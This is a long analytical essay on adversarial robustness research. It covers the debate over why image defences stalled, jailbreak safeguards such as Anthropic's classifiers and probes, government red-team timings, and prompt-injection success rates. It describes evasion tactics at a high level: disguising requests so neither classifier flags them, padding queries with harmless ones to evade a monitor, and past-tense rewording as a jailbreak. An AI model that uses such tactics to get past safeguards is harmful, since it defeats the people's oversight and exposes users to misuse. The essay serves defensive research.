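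Companies may not need a perfect defence if they combine several imperfect safeguards. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but object that outsiders cannot rigorously test systems that are complicated and secret. They cite earlier cases in which keeping researchers out led to serious security breaches. Their objection is more about what outsiders can know than about how safe the systems are, since a system can be hard to break even if nobody outside the company can measure how hard.

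The most direct objection to this view is that newer models resist attacks better, and developers have published evidence that they do. Rando and colleagues distinguish average attacks from the worst ones. A model that refuses most jailbreaks is better for most users, but a determined attacker needs only one that works, and in 2025 they thought robustness to the worst attacks had barely improved. The distinction is sound, but it leaves out how much effort an attack takes. If finding a working jailbreak takes weeks instead of minutes, fewer attackers will find one.

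### Whether slow progress proves difficulty

Slow progress can result from poor methods and badly chosen goals as well as from a very hard problem. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) blames misaligned research objectives for the slow progress of the same decade. It argues that researchers pursued better scores without rigorous standard tests, and so produced makeshift defences that later evaluations showed to be flawed. The record of broken defences fits both explanations, so it is not enough to choose between them.

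Carlini has doubted that difficulty is the whole explanation. In a set of slides, Carlini (2022) wrote "Defenses are really hard", then added "That can't be all though". He compared robustness research with symmetric-key cryptography, which protects messages with a shared secret key. He suggested that cryptographers had arrived within about six years at AES, a cipher he called "basically perfect". Robustness researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break after more than six years.

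The comparison with cryptography shows that a field can succeed against intelligent attackers, but the two problems may not be equally hard. The designer of a cipher can choose any way of scrambling a message that the owner of the key can reverse. Besides resisting attackers, a classifier has to agree with people about what a cat looks like, which nobody can write down as a rule.

Some of the failures were avoidable. In a blog post, Carlini described defences at leading conferences that only made the gradient hard to follow, a flaw researchers already knew about. Their papers had argued at length that the results did not depend on it. The difficulty of the problem did not force anyone to repeat a known mistake, though it may have made such mistakes more visible in print. If honest tests usually give disappointing results, papers with impressive results are more likely to contain errors.

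What counts as progress also matters. In a 2019 talk, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini noted that six years of work on adversarial examples looked much less impressive than three years of work on generating images. He proposed measuring progress by how much researchers had learned rather than by how much robustness they had gained. Several broken defences had taught them something, such as how a defence can hide its gradient. Even by this measure, he said, they had learned less than he had hoped.

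The best evidence that the problem is hard comes from Schmidt and colleagues' proof, which holds regardless of how well researchers tested their defences, and from the experiments with more data, which suggest that real images share some of the same difficulty. This evidence covers only small changes to images. For jailbreaks, Rando and colleagues give good reasons to expect slow progress, but no comparable proof.

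Money can also reduce the difficulty that comes from a shortage of data. Carmon and colleagues gained seven points of robust accuracy by adding images, and Prach and Lampert found steady gains with each doubling of the training set. The image problem could therefore be both hard and underfunded. If so, spending on data and computing would be a better measure than the number of papers of whether the effort was large enough.

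## The view that the effort was spent on the wrong problems

Defending image classifiers against small, bounded changes could be very hard without anyone needing the defence. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) tried to find out who needed it. They identified well over fifty recent papers on defences that used roughly the same rules, which allowed the attacker a small, bounded change to a randomly chosen image. Many of these papers called such attacks a danger to real products. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper, had helped to make these rules standard through his own work.

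### Who needs an invisible change

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by the limits they work under, and looked for a realistic example of each.

| What the attacker has to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Make a change that nobody can notice | No convincing case found |
| Keep the content of a particular image or video | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Submit something that seems ordinary | Slipping a command to a voice assistant while its owner is listening |
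| Deliver a certain kind of content | Getting spam or malware past a detector |
| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People who watch an illegal boxing stream want the attacker to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture. A spammer makes an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Some attackers would benefit from a subtle change, but if it failed, they could make a bigger one.

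The examples other researchers had used to justify their work did not fit the rules well either. The most common was a stop sign altered to confuse self-driving cars. Someone who wants to cause a crash can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. The cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them over. Another example was a cheque altered so that a machine reads too large an amount. A bank clerk who compares the picture of the cheque with the payment will reverse the payment, so the fraudster may do better with an ordinary forgery.

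An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues called this the test set attack. Many defences made it easier because they raised the error rate on unaltered images.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about this attack and set out his own view in the paper. He thought the number of errors mattered less than whether an attacker could find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. He also suggested choosing a defence by estimating how often attackers will be present. Suppose that a share *q* of inputs are attacks, that the ordinary model has clean accuracy *a*<sub>0</sub> and robust accuracy *r*<sub>0</sub>, and that the defended model has *a*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>1</sub>. The defended model makes fewer errors overall when

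$$q > \frac{a_0-a_1}{(a_0-a_1)+(r_1-r_0)}$$

The numerator is the accuracy that the defence loses on ordinary inputs, and *r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>0</sub> is the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that adversarial training lowered a small CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 93.1% to 82.6% and raised its accuracy under a standard gradient attack from 2.3% to 51.6%. By the formula, the training improves overall accuracy only if attacks make up more than about 17.5% of inputs. The threshold is lower if a successful attack does more damage than an ordinary mistake. A spam filter could well receive that high a share of attacks, but an app that sorts holiday photos probably would not.

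Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether robustness to small changes carried over to larger ones. They took Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken using the small changes it was trained to resist, and altered only the background, leaving the digit easy to read. Robust accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the picture at a random angle, usually fooled the network in about six tries. This was one network on a very simple task, but the result is awkward for the field. Goodfellow and his earlier co-authors had meant bounded changes as a toy problem whose solution would help with other problems, but the best defences were trained directly on the toy problem and seemed to help with little else.

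### What attackers did in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues compared research papers with attacks on working products. They searched the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 89% covered only neural networks and 63% used images, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only 20% included experiments on a system in real use, and 27% never mentioned costs.

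Defence papers commonly assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model. More and more attack papers assumed limited knowledge or a limited number of queries, but they used terms inconsistently. For example, a "white-box" attacker knew the training data in one paper but not in another. The subjects were also becoming more varied. Images appeared in over three quarters of the 2019 papers and in half of those from 2021.

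The paper had a co-author who worked at Meta, and it describes how Facebook stops spam. The system first looks for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual activity. Researchers usually attack the last step, in which a classifier examines the content. A blocked spammer cannot tell which layer was responsible. The paper explains this design but not how often spammers get through it.

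To study attackers themselves, Apruzzese and colleagues used data from a security company's detector of phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of them until they had found 100 possible adversarial examples. The tricks were simple. Of the 100 pages, 25 changed the style of the imitated company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 cropped it. None seemed to have been made by calculating gradients, although the researchers admit that only the attacker could say for certain.

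The sample is also weaker evidence about successful attacks than about clumsy ones. An attack that worked perfectly would have made the detector confident that the page was safe, so the page would never have reached the uncertain pile.

Simple methods also won contests. In a 2020 competition, entrants had to get 50 malicious programs past several detectors. The winners hid each program inside another one and beat every detector, including the best defence, which had stopped 77% of all the malware submitted. A phishing contest the next year showed how poorly the number of queries, the usual measure of the resources an attack needs, reflects effort. The winning team used 320 queries but finished on day 42, while a lone contestant who came third used 608 and finished on day 12.

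Attackers had little reason to compute gradients while blurring a logo still worked. If defenders stopped such simple tricks, some attackers might start using the methods that researchers had studied.

### Defending the model instead of the system

Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers expected the model to withstand attacks on its own, although companies always use it as part of a larger system. IBM's open-source robustness toolbox listed 31 defences against altered inputs, all of which changed the model or filtered its inputs rather than monitoring the user. The standard test of a classifier lets an attacker guess indefinitely, whereas a website locks an account after a few wrong passwords.

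They complain that attack papers, meanwhile, are allowed to make generous assumptions. Their example is a 2023 attack by Xu, Hao and colleagues on software that spots hospital staff opening patient records without good reason. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who is assumed to know the inner workings of the detector. Even in the weaker version, the attacker knows roughly 30% of the week's record requests, or some 24,700. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, sees 140. An insider in the IT department might know more, but could also bypass the detector altogether.

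Eykholt and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers 100 times each and succeeded every time. An attack that saw only the outputs needed about 72 queries on average against an adversarially trained network, and many of those queries were nearly identical. To show what a defender could do, they then added a monitor that raised an alarm when a new query nearly duplicated one of the last 50. With the monitor, the attacker succeeded before being caught 13 times out of 100 against the adversarially trained network and 24 times out of 100 against an ordinary one.

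The experiment also included an adaptive attack, which mixed harmless images in with the suspicious ones. With 35 harmless rounds between attacking rounds, the attacker still succeeded only 23 times, but with more than 35 it almost always succeeded, because each suspicious query was no longer in the monitor's memory when the next one arrived. An attacker who guessed the length of that memory could therefore beat the monitor by sending several hundred extra queries. Someone could also use ordinary-looking queries to train a copy of the model, then attack the copy in private. The experiment supports the modest claim that monitoring makes attacks slower and more expensive.

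The monitor raised no false alarms on more than 132,000 images and voice commands from three test collections, though near-duplicates may be more common in real use than in such collections.

### Narrower problems for language models

Schwinn and colleagues also think researchers chose the wrong problems. But while Gilmer and colleagues wanted problems closer to real threats, Schwinn and colleagues want academics working on language models to choose narrower problems that they can measure, even if these are less realistic.

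Critics complain that a typical jailbreak test has too many parts, from the choice of harmful requests to the model that judges the replies, and that changing any of them can alter the score. The score may also reflect things other than robustness. Some developers chose not to train their models to avoid reproducing copyrighted text, and those models get low robustness scores on tests that count this as a failure.

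In a simpler test, an attacker could try to make a model use a slur, which a program can detect without a judge. Another test could use a model trained to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden phrase. Researchers would then know that a successful input exists, and there would be no dispute about whether an attack had found the key. Schwinn and colleagues also ask for public leaderboards and work on open models, whose versions stay fixed. They see no need to study the newest products, since nobody has made even a small open model robust.

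They acknowledge the drawbacks of narrow tests. People, rather than an automated search, discovered that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models of the time, and a narrow test might never have revealed this. Real products also surround the model with filters and monitoring, which a test of the model alone leaves out. Gilmer and colleagues had made a similar point about images, and work on handwritten digits showed that a defence can do well on a narrow problem and fail just outside it.

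### Why researchers chose these problems

The critics think researchers were responding to what conferences reward. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, points out that an attack paper needs only one success, which can be against one version of one model in favourable conditions, and that each new product offers another target. A defence paper has to claim that a method will hold against many attacks on many models, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Readers also find a surprising weakness more interesting than a small improvement.

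By Zhang's count, security conferences favour attack papers more strongly than AI conferences do, which suggests that reviewers' tastes matter. But the count covers only papers cited in surveys, not all the papers researchers submitted. Part of the imbalance may also come from secrecy, since companies have little reason to publish their defences. University researchers can also demonstrate an attack much more easily than they can rebuild a company's product to withstand it.

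Eykholt and colleagues say that reviewers demand near-perfection from defences. They quote a reviewer who dismissed one defence as "merely a clever version of gradient masking", meaning that it only hid the gradient from attackers. The reviewer didn't describe an attack that would beat it. Another reviewer asked for adaptive tests that the researchers had already run, and didn't answer when the researchers asked how to improve those tests. These are two anecdotes, and Eykholt and colleagues take no view on whether the defences worked. Reviewers also had reason to be suspicious, because so many published defences had failed.

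The record of failures suggests that reviewers were often too easily impressed by the poorly tested benchmark scores that Schwinn and colleagues complain about. A defence that adds three points of robust accuracy looks less impressive than one that appears to add forty, and a reviewer cannot rerun the experiments to check either result. Researchers therefore have more reason to make bold claims than to look hard for flaws in them. Schwinn and colleagues expect fewer outsiders to find such flaws after publication in work on language models, because the tests cost more and take more work.

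### Replies to the critics

Rando and colleagues argue that resistance to bounded changes is necessary for robustness, though not sufficient, and that it let researchers compare methods numerically. This is a fair defence of the research, but it applies to models more than to systems. Facebook can keep out most spam with a classifier that is easy to fool, provided spammers seldom get enough tries at it. The defences around a model help less against someone who arrives with an attack already prepared, and Eykholt and colleagues agree that only a robust model will work in that case.

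Another reply is that a field that cannot stop tiny changes to an image is unlikely to stop people who can type anything. Gilmer and colleagues' digit experiment does not refute this, because failing at an easy problem can be a bad sign even if solving it would not have been enough. But the image problem may not be easier in every respect. Filters for altered images had to find changes too small to see, and the classifier's output was only a label. With a language model, a second model can check both the request and the reply for signs of harm. Schwinn and colleagues, who stress how hard language models are to test, acknowledge that such filters had produced strong results.

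The work on images also taught researchers how to test a defence. In his slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini says researchers had become "really good at knowing how to evaluate correctly, if you try hard". The main lesson, that testers must adapt their attacks to the defence, also applies to language models, where simple changes to existing attacks have broken some defences that seemed robust. Other lessons apply less well. Carlini and colleagues' guidance for image classifiers recommends removing all limits on the attacker and checking that the defence fails. If it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without limits, so the check reveals much less.

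Some researchers never meant to protect a product. *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes the two purposes named in its title. According to the post, experts usually know the distinction, but journalists and policymakers often miss it. Goodfellow likewise defended small changes as a subject for basic research that might help security later. Gilmer and colleagues accepted such research but objected to papers that claimed to improve security without naming anyone who would carry out the attack. Carlini raises the same objection in his slides, where he asks "Who even is the adversary here?" and calls for more attacks and defences on practical systems.

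A realistic adversary may since have appeared, a possibility that Gilmer and colleagues allowed for. People now ask chatbots about pictures that they can also see, so someone who wants to mislead both the chatbot and its user needs a change that the user will not notice. The 2026 experiments on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that methods from the image literature are good enough for such attacks. The old problem now looks less artificial than it did in 2018, but that doesn't mean that most earlier researchers had such an attacker in mind when they chose their rules.

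### How the predictions differ from those of the hard-problem view

The field may have been held back because researchers chose the wrong target, because the target was very hard to reach, or both. If the target was wrong, robust accuracy on standard image tests could rise for years without making products much harder to attack, and more money for the same kind of work would change little. If the target was reasonable but very hard to reach, extra data and computing should bring slow but worthwhile gains, as they did for Carmon and colleagues.

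Better measurement should also have different effects under the two views. Schwinn and colleagues expect narrow, reliable tests to lead to steady progress on language models, and they promised to check after a year or more how well their arguments had held up. On the hard-problem view, good tests would mainly produce more accurate reports of failure, because a researcher might know exactly how often attackers extract the secret key and still be unable to stop them.

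The sharpest disagreement is about safeguards outside the model. If the field's mistake was to defend only the model, developers who add filters, monitoring and account bans should see results quickly, even if the model itself remains easy to fool. If the real difficulty is intelligent attackers, they should adapt to each new layer, as they could with the query monitor. The two views differ most clearly on how much effort a jailbreak will take, which should rise steeply if system-wide defence was what the field lacked and stay low if attackers can adapt to each layer easily.

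## The view that the effort is now paying off against jailbreaks

By late 2025, some AI systems had become much harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to help with the misuse of biology. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second system took them more than seven hours and required a new attack.

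Both attacks were universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. Developers worry most about these because making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner needs help with all of them and cannot tell when an answer is wrong. AISI credits the progress to extra layers of safeguards that several companies had added. The best documented are classifiers that check users' requests and the model's replies.

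### How classifier safeguards work

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built its classifiers from a written policy that lists permitted and restricted subjects in ordinary language. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this policy a constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The version for chemical weapons permits explanations of school chemistry but restricts advice on obtaining or purifying dangerous chemicals.

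A language model without refusal training then writes requests on all these subjects, along with harmful and harmless replies. The developers translate and reword these synthetic examples, disguise some with known jailbreak techniques, and use another model to invent new attacks. They also add ordinary requests so that the classifiers learn not to flag them. If a new danger appears, the developers can change the policy and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

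Anthropic used the examples to train two classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's whole request before the model answers, and the output classifier checks the reply as the model generates it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a set threshold. Because the output classifier doesn't need to wait for the full reply, users can still watch the answer appear word by word.

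An attacker therefore has to get past the two classifiers and the model's refusal training. If each of the three layers let through 10% of attacks, and their failures were unrelated, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. But a trick that fools one layer may well fool another, so the benefit depends on how different the layers' mistakes are.

### What the first tests showed

Anthropic tested two versions of the system in different ways. For the first, it invited 405 people to look for universal jailbreaks and offered rewards of up to $15,000. The testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent about 4,700 hours on the task (possibly 3,200 to 7,400), or roughly two and a half years of full-time work for one person.

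Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nobody got more than six answers that were about as detailed as an unprotected model's. One tester seemed to have succeeded, but a software error had sent up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the response.

This version refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. For the second version, Anthropic trained new classifiers to block information about chemical weapons and tested them automatically with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The classifiers reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests, and the computing needed to run the model rose by 23.7%.

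People spent thousands of hours attacking the strict version, but the practical version, which had the low refusal rate, faced automated tests instead. If 5% of attempts succeed, a persistent attacker could still get an answer, although a single answer is much less useful than a universal jailbreak.

### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing of the original design, a pair of input and output classifiers, found 13 high-risk jailbreaks. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and each of those took an average of 27 hours to find. Some attacks exploited the split between the two classifiers by disguising a request or a reply so that neither looked harmful on its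 own.

Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. This made it harder for attackers to find disguises that worked, but the classifier cost 50% more to run than the original pair. To save money, Anthropic added a cheap first check on all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier.

In the final version, this first check is a linear probe. A language model turns each token into long lists of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. This adds very little computation because the model calculates the numbers anyway. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

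Training the probe was tricky, because each example has one label for the whole conversation. A harmful conversation can begin with the same polite opening as a harmless one, and ordinary training would push the probe to rate that opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each position *t* in the conversation a weight in the training loss:

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

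Here *z̄<sub>t</sub>* is the probe's average score over the latest 16 tokens, and τ, which is set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. A position with a score of 3 gets about 148 times the weight of one with a score of −2. The probe is therefore penalized little for giving a harmless opening a low score, but heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation. Averaging over 16 tokens keeps a single suspicious word from triggering a block.

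The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines their scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic tested each stage of the redesign by paying people to attack it.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Computing cost relative to the original pair | Ordinary requests refused |
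|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in compute. If the original pair of classifiers added about 24% to the compute needed to run a model, as it did in 2025, the final system adds less than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the original design refused only 0.073% in their own comparison, so most of the improvement seems to have come from something other than the new design.

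The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Testers made 198,000 attempts on the final system over about 1,736 hours and found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours, and no universal one. But if the system were only as robust as the two classifiers in sequence, that many attempts would produce an average of 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks, and the chance of finding no more than one would be 48%. Even if it were only as robust as the original pair, the chance would be about 12%. These calculations assume that the tests were equally demanding, although Anthropic changed the questions and rewards over the course of testing.

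Paid testers can also miss universal jailbreaks. They found no universal jailbreak against the two classifiers in sequence either, but experts outside the reward programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

Jailbreaks may make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises that lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. If every jailbreak lowered performance that much, even a successful attacker would gain little. The large difference between the two scores suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers performance less.

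### How many hours experts need

Developers design such tests and decide what counts as success, so outside measurements are a useful check. AISI has worked with most of the leading developers, and the time it has needed to jailbreak models is the closest thing to a public record of how much harder jailbreaking has become.

In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, the head of AISI's attack team, said his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biology requests but only about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, a safety document published with the model later that year, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round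 of testing, often within hours.

| Target | Subject | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| First system in AISI's comparison | Biology | 10 minutes |
| System that came out six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours |
| One model in Davies's talk | Biology | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| Newest ChatGPT in May 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hacking | Often within hours, with inside information |

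These figures suggest that strong protection spread from biology to hacking, but they don't prove it, because Davies did not say which other subjects took 10 minutes. None of the 2026 times is for biology, so we can't tell from them whether biology, which had the strongest early defences, has become any harder to jailbreak since.

The testers' methods were also changing. Davies said his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, so six hours in 2026 may represent a stronger defence than seven hours in 2025. Better tools can also break the same defence faster. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a program does most of the searching, expert hours leave out much of the work an attack takes.

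When AISI's team tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and it received immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. A criminal would lack this help, so the time the team took may underestimate the work a real attacker would need, although someone with stolen documents or a well-placed accomplice might have some of the same advantages.

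OpenAI had also searched for universal jailbreaks itself, using over 700,000 hours of computing on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100. The best one it found barely reduced the model's abilities. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak succeeded 10% of the time against the initial safeguards and 0% after repairs. AISI still found other universal jailbreaks. OpenAI worked to fix those too, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

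GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private testing organisations found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to bypass the policy and leave the model able to do the harmful task. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI made changes to stop them.

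The model itself had also become better at refusing. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can exaggerate a newer model's improvement because, according to the system card, OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests use prompts designed to beat earlier models. To check whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts in each fixed test from an automated attacker that it had not used to generate training data. It also ran conversations in which attackers adapted to the model's replies, and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt. Astra improved on earlier models in these tests too.

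### Giving models more time to reason

Developers may also be able to make a model more robust by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* on o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models that reason step by step. They gave the models no adversarial training for the tasks and did not adjust the reasoning to the type of attack. In many cases, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, with important exceptions.

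This result was hopeful because developers were already making models reason for longer to improve their abilities. If longer reasoning also made models robust, it would no longer be true that general progress barely helps robustness, as Hendrycks and his co-author had judged earlier.

A later paper, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), found similar gains when smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, were made to reason for longer. But when attackers could access the reasoning steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A company can hide its model's reasoning from users, but anyone who runs an open model can read all of it.

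*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust. It proposes that a model can use the extra time to follow its safety instructions only if the parts of an attacked input resemble something in its training data. If so, even light training on attacked data should make each additional unit of reasoning more useful. Reasoning time would add to the benefits of adversarial training but could not replace it.

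AISI's data also suggest that a model's general ability has little effect on its robustness. In a public competition to attack AI agents, models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on the effort and resources developers had put into them.

### Published defences under stronger attacks

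Defences from research papers have a much worse record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using adaptive attacks backed by considerable resources. The original papers mostly reported attack success rates close to zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The gap came from the original tests. Researchers typically evaluate such defences on a fixed list of known attacks, or with automated attacks that use little computing power and are not designed for the defence being tested. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same fault in tests of image defences five years earlier.

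The result casts doubt on some of the optimists' numbers as well. The 95% refusal rate for Constitutional Classifiers came from an automated test, and some of OpenAI's comparisons use fixed prompts. The reward programmes and AISI's work are more informative because the testers could change their approach whenever an attack failed.

*The Attacker Moves Second* does not show that commercial safeguards are as weak as the defences it tested. It tested them individually, whereas a company can combine several and repair them after a successful attack. Attackers can also spend as long as they like on a published defence, which does not change after release.

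### Prompt injection in 2026

Prompt injection is harder to catch with classifiers that look for dangerous subjects. An instruction to forward an email or approve a payment can be innocent in itself and still be an attack because it came from a web page rather than the user, so the model has to keep track of whose instructions to follow.

OpenAI tries to teach this by adversarial training, using an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Rando and colleagues had doubted that automated attacks on language models were strong enough to help much. GPT-Red's results give some reason to think this is becoming less of a problem.

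In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect prompt injection, 3.77% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against GPT-6 Astra, about 18 times fewer. However, OpenAI used the attacker GPT-Red in both training and testing, so the result partly measures how well Astra learned to resist that particular attacker.

An outside test showed a smaller improvement. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, used 1,810 attacks from its public competitions to see whether hidden instructions could make an agent steal data, delete files or transfer money. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, about a third of the 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance per attempt would be about 0.6% for Astra and 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

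Gray Swan collected the attacks in the first months of 2026, before Astra came out, so their creators could not have adapted them to Astra. The 8.5% therefore measures how well Astra resists attacks made before its release, and someone who studied the model might do better.

Even a very low failure rate can be a problem when many people use the same product. At 0.21%, about one attack in 480 works. If 10,000 agents read a web page containing a malicious instruction, about 21 would follow it at that rate. A user whose agent has access to a bank account might reasonably want a lower risk than this average.

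### Where the gains came from

The average attack, such as an amateur's use of a prompt copied from the internet, now fails much more often, at least against the best-defended systems. By the time of its 2025 report, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, but finding one had become much harder for some of them. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that two of four leading models had resisted every attack its testers ran, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000. A patient expert with money could still expect to succeed against many systems.

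People also disagree about what counts as success. Soon after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic later published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Such a scale could help outsiders distinguish a jailbreak that produces one embarrassing answer from one that reliably produces dangerous instructions, though Anthropic has an interest in how its own product scores.

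Deployed safeguards produced most of the measured gains, and the academic defences that researchers re-tested produced few that lasted. Part of the difference is that a company can ban accounts, watch for repeated attempts and keep the details of its filters secret, while a defence in a published paper can't. A company can also limit the damage when it suspects an attack. For example, Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 pass hacking requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model.

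This supports Eykholt and colleagues' argument that researchers should defend whole systems, not just models. But OpenAI trained the model itself to resist prompt injection, and its fixed jailbreak tests of Astra left out the surrounding safeguards, so some of the recent gains are in the models. The methods also draw heavily on published research. Linear probes came from work on how neural networks represent information, and adversarial training came from work on images. Universities supplied many of the ideas, and companies had the money to combine them, pay people to attack the result and fix the weaknesses they found.

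Few of these gains extend to open models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any classifiers, and the developer cannot repair a copy on someone else's computer. AISI estimated that open models are four to eight months behind closed models in ability. Safeguards on the leading closed models may therefore delay the misuse of a new ability by less than a year. AISI thinks the delay is still worth having, because governments and companies can use it to prepare for when the ability is cheap and widely available.

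## How many papers have been written

Counts of papers on adversarial robustness range from under 800 to about 33,000. The lowest covers three conferences and leaves out most work on image classifiers. The highest covers English-language research worldwide and probably includes papers on attacks that have little to do with altered inputs. Both can be right, but their value as evidence about neglect depends on what they include.

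### Carlini's list and its continuation

The best-known count is Carlini's list of arXiv papers that were mainly about adversarial examples or used them extensively. Researchers post papers on arXiv, often before a journal or conference has accepted them. Lorenz (2024) kept a parallel list using the same rule and warned that he could not guarantee catching every paper because there were so many.

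Carlini said in November 2019 that his list had more than 1,000 papers. It grew by an average of roughly 180 papers a month until it stopped at 13,697 in September 2025, so about nine in ten of its entries were added after November 2019. Waseda University's continuation added 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, bringing the two lists to a total of 16,503 entries.

The continuation has grown by about 244 papers a month, or eight a day. Between February and August 2026, the monthly total was lowest in July, at 220, and highest in May, at 341, perhaps because researchers submit to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, in May. The continuation's average rate is about a third higher than the average for Carlini's list since 2019, but this doesn't prove that research has sped up. The earlier average covers almost six years, during which the rate probably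 rose, and the papers in the two lists were chosen differently.

Nobody picks the papers for the continuation by hand. Every week a program collects new submissions, and a classifier trained on Carlini's list gives each one a score based on the words it contains:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i t_i)}}$$

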